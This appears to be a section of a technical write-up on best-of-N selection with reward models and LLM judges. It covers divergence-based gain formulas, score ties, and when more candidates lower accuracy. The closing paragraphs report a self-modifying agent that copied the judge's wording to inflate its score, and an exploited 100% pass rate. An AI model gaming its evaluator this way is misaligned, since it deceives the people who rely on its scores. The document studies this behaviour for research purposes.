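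Choi and colleagues work out how much quality a small divergence brings. They consider a policy that multiplies each response's probability by an exponential function of its score. At a small divergence D, the average quality changes by about

A·√D + B·D, where A = √2 × correlation between score and quality × standard deviation of quality

The second coefficient, B, depends on the shape of the relationship and is negative if the gain starts to level off. Gao and colleagues found this form by fitting curves, with α = A and β = −B. At the same small divergence, a judge whose scores correlate twice as strongly with quality produces twice the gain.

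Best-of-N selection depends on how well scores correlate with quality within each prompt. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the quality labels across all responses, but only 0.27 within prompts. At a divergence of 0.1 nats, these correlations predict gains of 0.21 and 0.12 standard deviations, so a prediction based on the usual overall correlation would be almost twice the gain that selection could achieve.

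Choi and colleagues checked their approximation only up to 0.1 nats, and best-of-2 selection usually exceeds that. Of 2,101 best-of-N results, four fell within that range. In all four, N was 2 and 85–89% of the texts shared the top score.

They also trained a small model on pairs of better and worse responses and measured the outcome with a separate reward model. At an average divergence of 0.040 nats, the reward rose by 0.021, compared with 0.042 for the ideal exponential policy. When they replaced a judge's scores with random or shuffled ones, the average gain was close to zero.

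The GSM8K experiments by Schweisthal and colleagues show how wide the range can be at large N. The researchers sampled 512 responses to each math problem from three small models and used two reward models to select among them. Both reward models output decimal scores, so if responses rarely repeat, the divergence at N = 256 is about 4.5 nats for all six pairings of small model and reward model.

| Model that writes the answers | Change in accuracy, OASST reward model | Change in accuracy, Skywork reward model |
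|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 points | +23.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 points | +15.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 points | +3.1 points |

For Qwen with the OASST reward model, the best number of candidates is one. The average score still rises with N, so neither the score nor the divergence shows this.

Checking quality directly is more reliable but still requires caution. In 100 trials of Schweisthal and colleagues' estimator with the Qwen–OASST combination, choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy led to a harmful choice 73% of the time. Requiring strong statistical evidence of an improvement before using more than one candidate reduced this to 14%.

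### When more candidates make the answers worse

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain when quality can fall as N grows. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at rank u. The winner's rank has density N·u^(N−1), so

average quality of the winner = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

They prove that as N grows, this average can't have more turning points than Q has as u grows. The average can therefore fall only if higher-ranked responses are worse than lower-ranked ones somewhere in the ranking.

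Their theorem assumes continuous scores, but it carries over to ties. Random tie-breaking gives the same policy as adding a tiny random number to each score, which makes the scores continuous and turns Q into a staircase with one step per score level. If Q_k is the average quality of responses at level k, the effect of one more candidate is

change in average quality from N to N+1 = Σ_k F_k^N·(1−F_k)·(Q_{k+1} − Q_k)

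where k runs from the lowest level to the one just below the highest. The first two factors give the chance that all N candidates score k or less and the next one scores higher.

With a pass/fail judge, this sum has only one term, and its sign never changes. Quality therefore either rises with every added candidate or falls with every added candidate, so a curve that peaks and then declines requires at least three score levels. If quality falls with a pass/fail judge, it falls from the second candidate on, and even a small test of best-of-2 selection could reveal the decline.

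With more score levels, the result depends on which answers share the top score. For the judge that gives scores from 6 to 10, suppose the share of correct answers rises from 20% at a score of 6 to 40% at 7, 60% at 8 and 80% at 9, but falls to 50% at 10 because the judge overrates confident answers. The table compares this judge with one that merges 9 and 10 into a single score.

| N | Accuracy, 9 and 10 separate | Divergence (nats) | Accuracy, 9 and 10 merged | Divergence (nats) |
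|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.5% | 0 | 60.5% | 0 |
| 4 | 70.8% | 0.549 | 72.9% | 0.528 |
| 16 | 63.2% | 1.514 | 75.7% | 1.042 |
| 64 | 51.1% | 2.769 | 75.7% | 1.050 |
| Limit | 50.0% | 2.996 | 75.7% | 1.050 |

With separate scores, accuracy peaks at about five candidates and eventually falls below that of a random response. Merging the two levels removes the decline, although the judge is no better at recognizing correct answers. Most responses in the merged level are correct ones that had scored 9, so random tie-breaking usually picks a correct response. A team that saw only the plateau at 75.7% might trust the judge, ask it for finer scores, and see accuracy decline.

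A maximum score can help in a similar way when a judge occasionally makes huge errors. Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the winner's quality eventually returns to that of a random response as N grows, because nearly all the highest scores are mistakes. If the scale has a maximum, many good responses tie with those mistakes at the top. Under random tie-breaking, the winner's quality then settles at the average for responses with the maximum score, which in this model is better than that of a random response.

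In practice, Gui and colleagues found few declines in accuracy when they examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of the ranking were less accurate than average, and all six involved MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32. With three others, selection reduced accuracy from N = 2 onward, and the losses were between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

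These results don't rule out declines at larger N. A flaw confined to the top 1% of the ranking affects at most 27.5% of selections at N = 32, but up to 92% at N = 256.

A separate test in the same paper used 500 math problems, with a fixed set of 256 answers to each, and changed only what the Tulu reward model received. Accuracy showed no significant decline when the model received both the problem and the answer, but when it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6.0 points at N = 256. The missing problem was probably not the only cause, because the input format also changed. The formula gives the same divergence in both cases, because the candidates and N were the same.

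The corresponding check for a whole-number judge is to label a sample of responses from the top two score levels on each kind of prompt and see whether the higher level is really better. If it is worse, adding candidates will eventually do harm.

### Experiments with whole-number judges

Gao and colleagues, Schweisthal and colleagues, and Gui and colleagues all used reward models with fine-grained scores. A brief search found no experiment that measures true quality over a wide range of N using a judge that gives whole-number scores. Landesberg's tests stop at four candidates, which is too few to show much over-optimization.

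The closest match is *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), which uses a language-model judge to choose among eight attempts at converting a table. When two attempts clearly differed in quality, the judge still gave both the same score in 42.2% of pairs on one dataset and 23.6% on another.

On 40 tables, the judge's choices were no better than random ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference in accuracy between the judge's choices and random ones was 0.0027 when the program broke ties by taking the earliest attempt, −0.0003 when it took the latest and 0.0045 when it picked among the tied attempts at random. These three rules give the same policy when the attempts are independent, so their differences are only sampling noise. The judge was of little use for selection in this experiment, but one value of N and 40 tables aren't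 enough to show whether more candidates would have done harm.

The evidence of harm is clearer when an optimizer can do more than choose among independent samples. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly changes itself to satisfy a language-model judge. It learned to copy the judge's wording because that earned a high score more easily than becoming more precise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an exploited pass rate of 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases, against a clean baseline of 68.1%.

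Best-of-N selection that starts from a pass rate of 68.1% and breaks ties at random can make a response at most 1.47 times as likely as before. An agent that rewrites itself has no such limit, because each change gives it a new distribution of responses, which may include some the original model would almost never have written.
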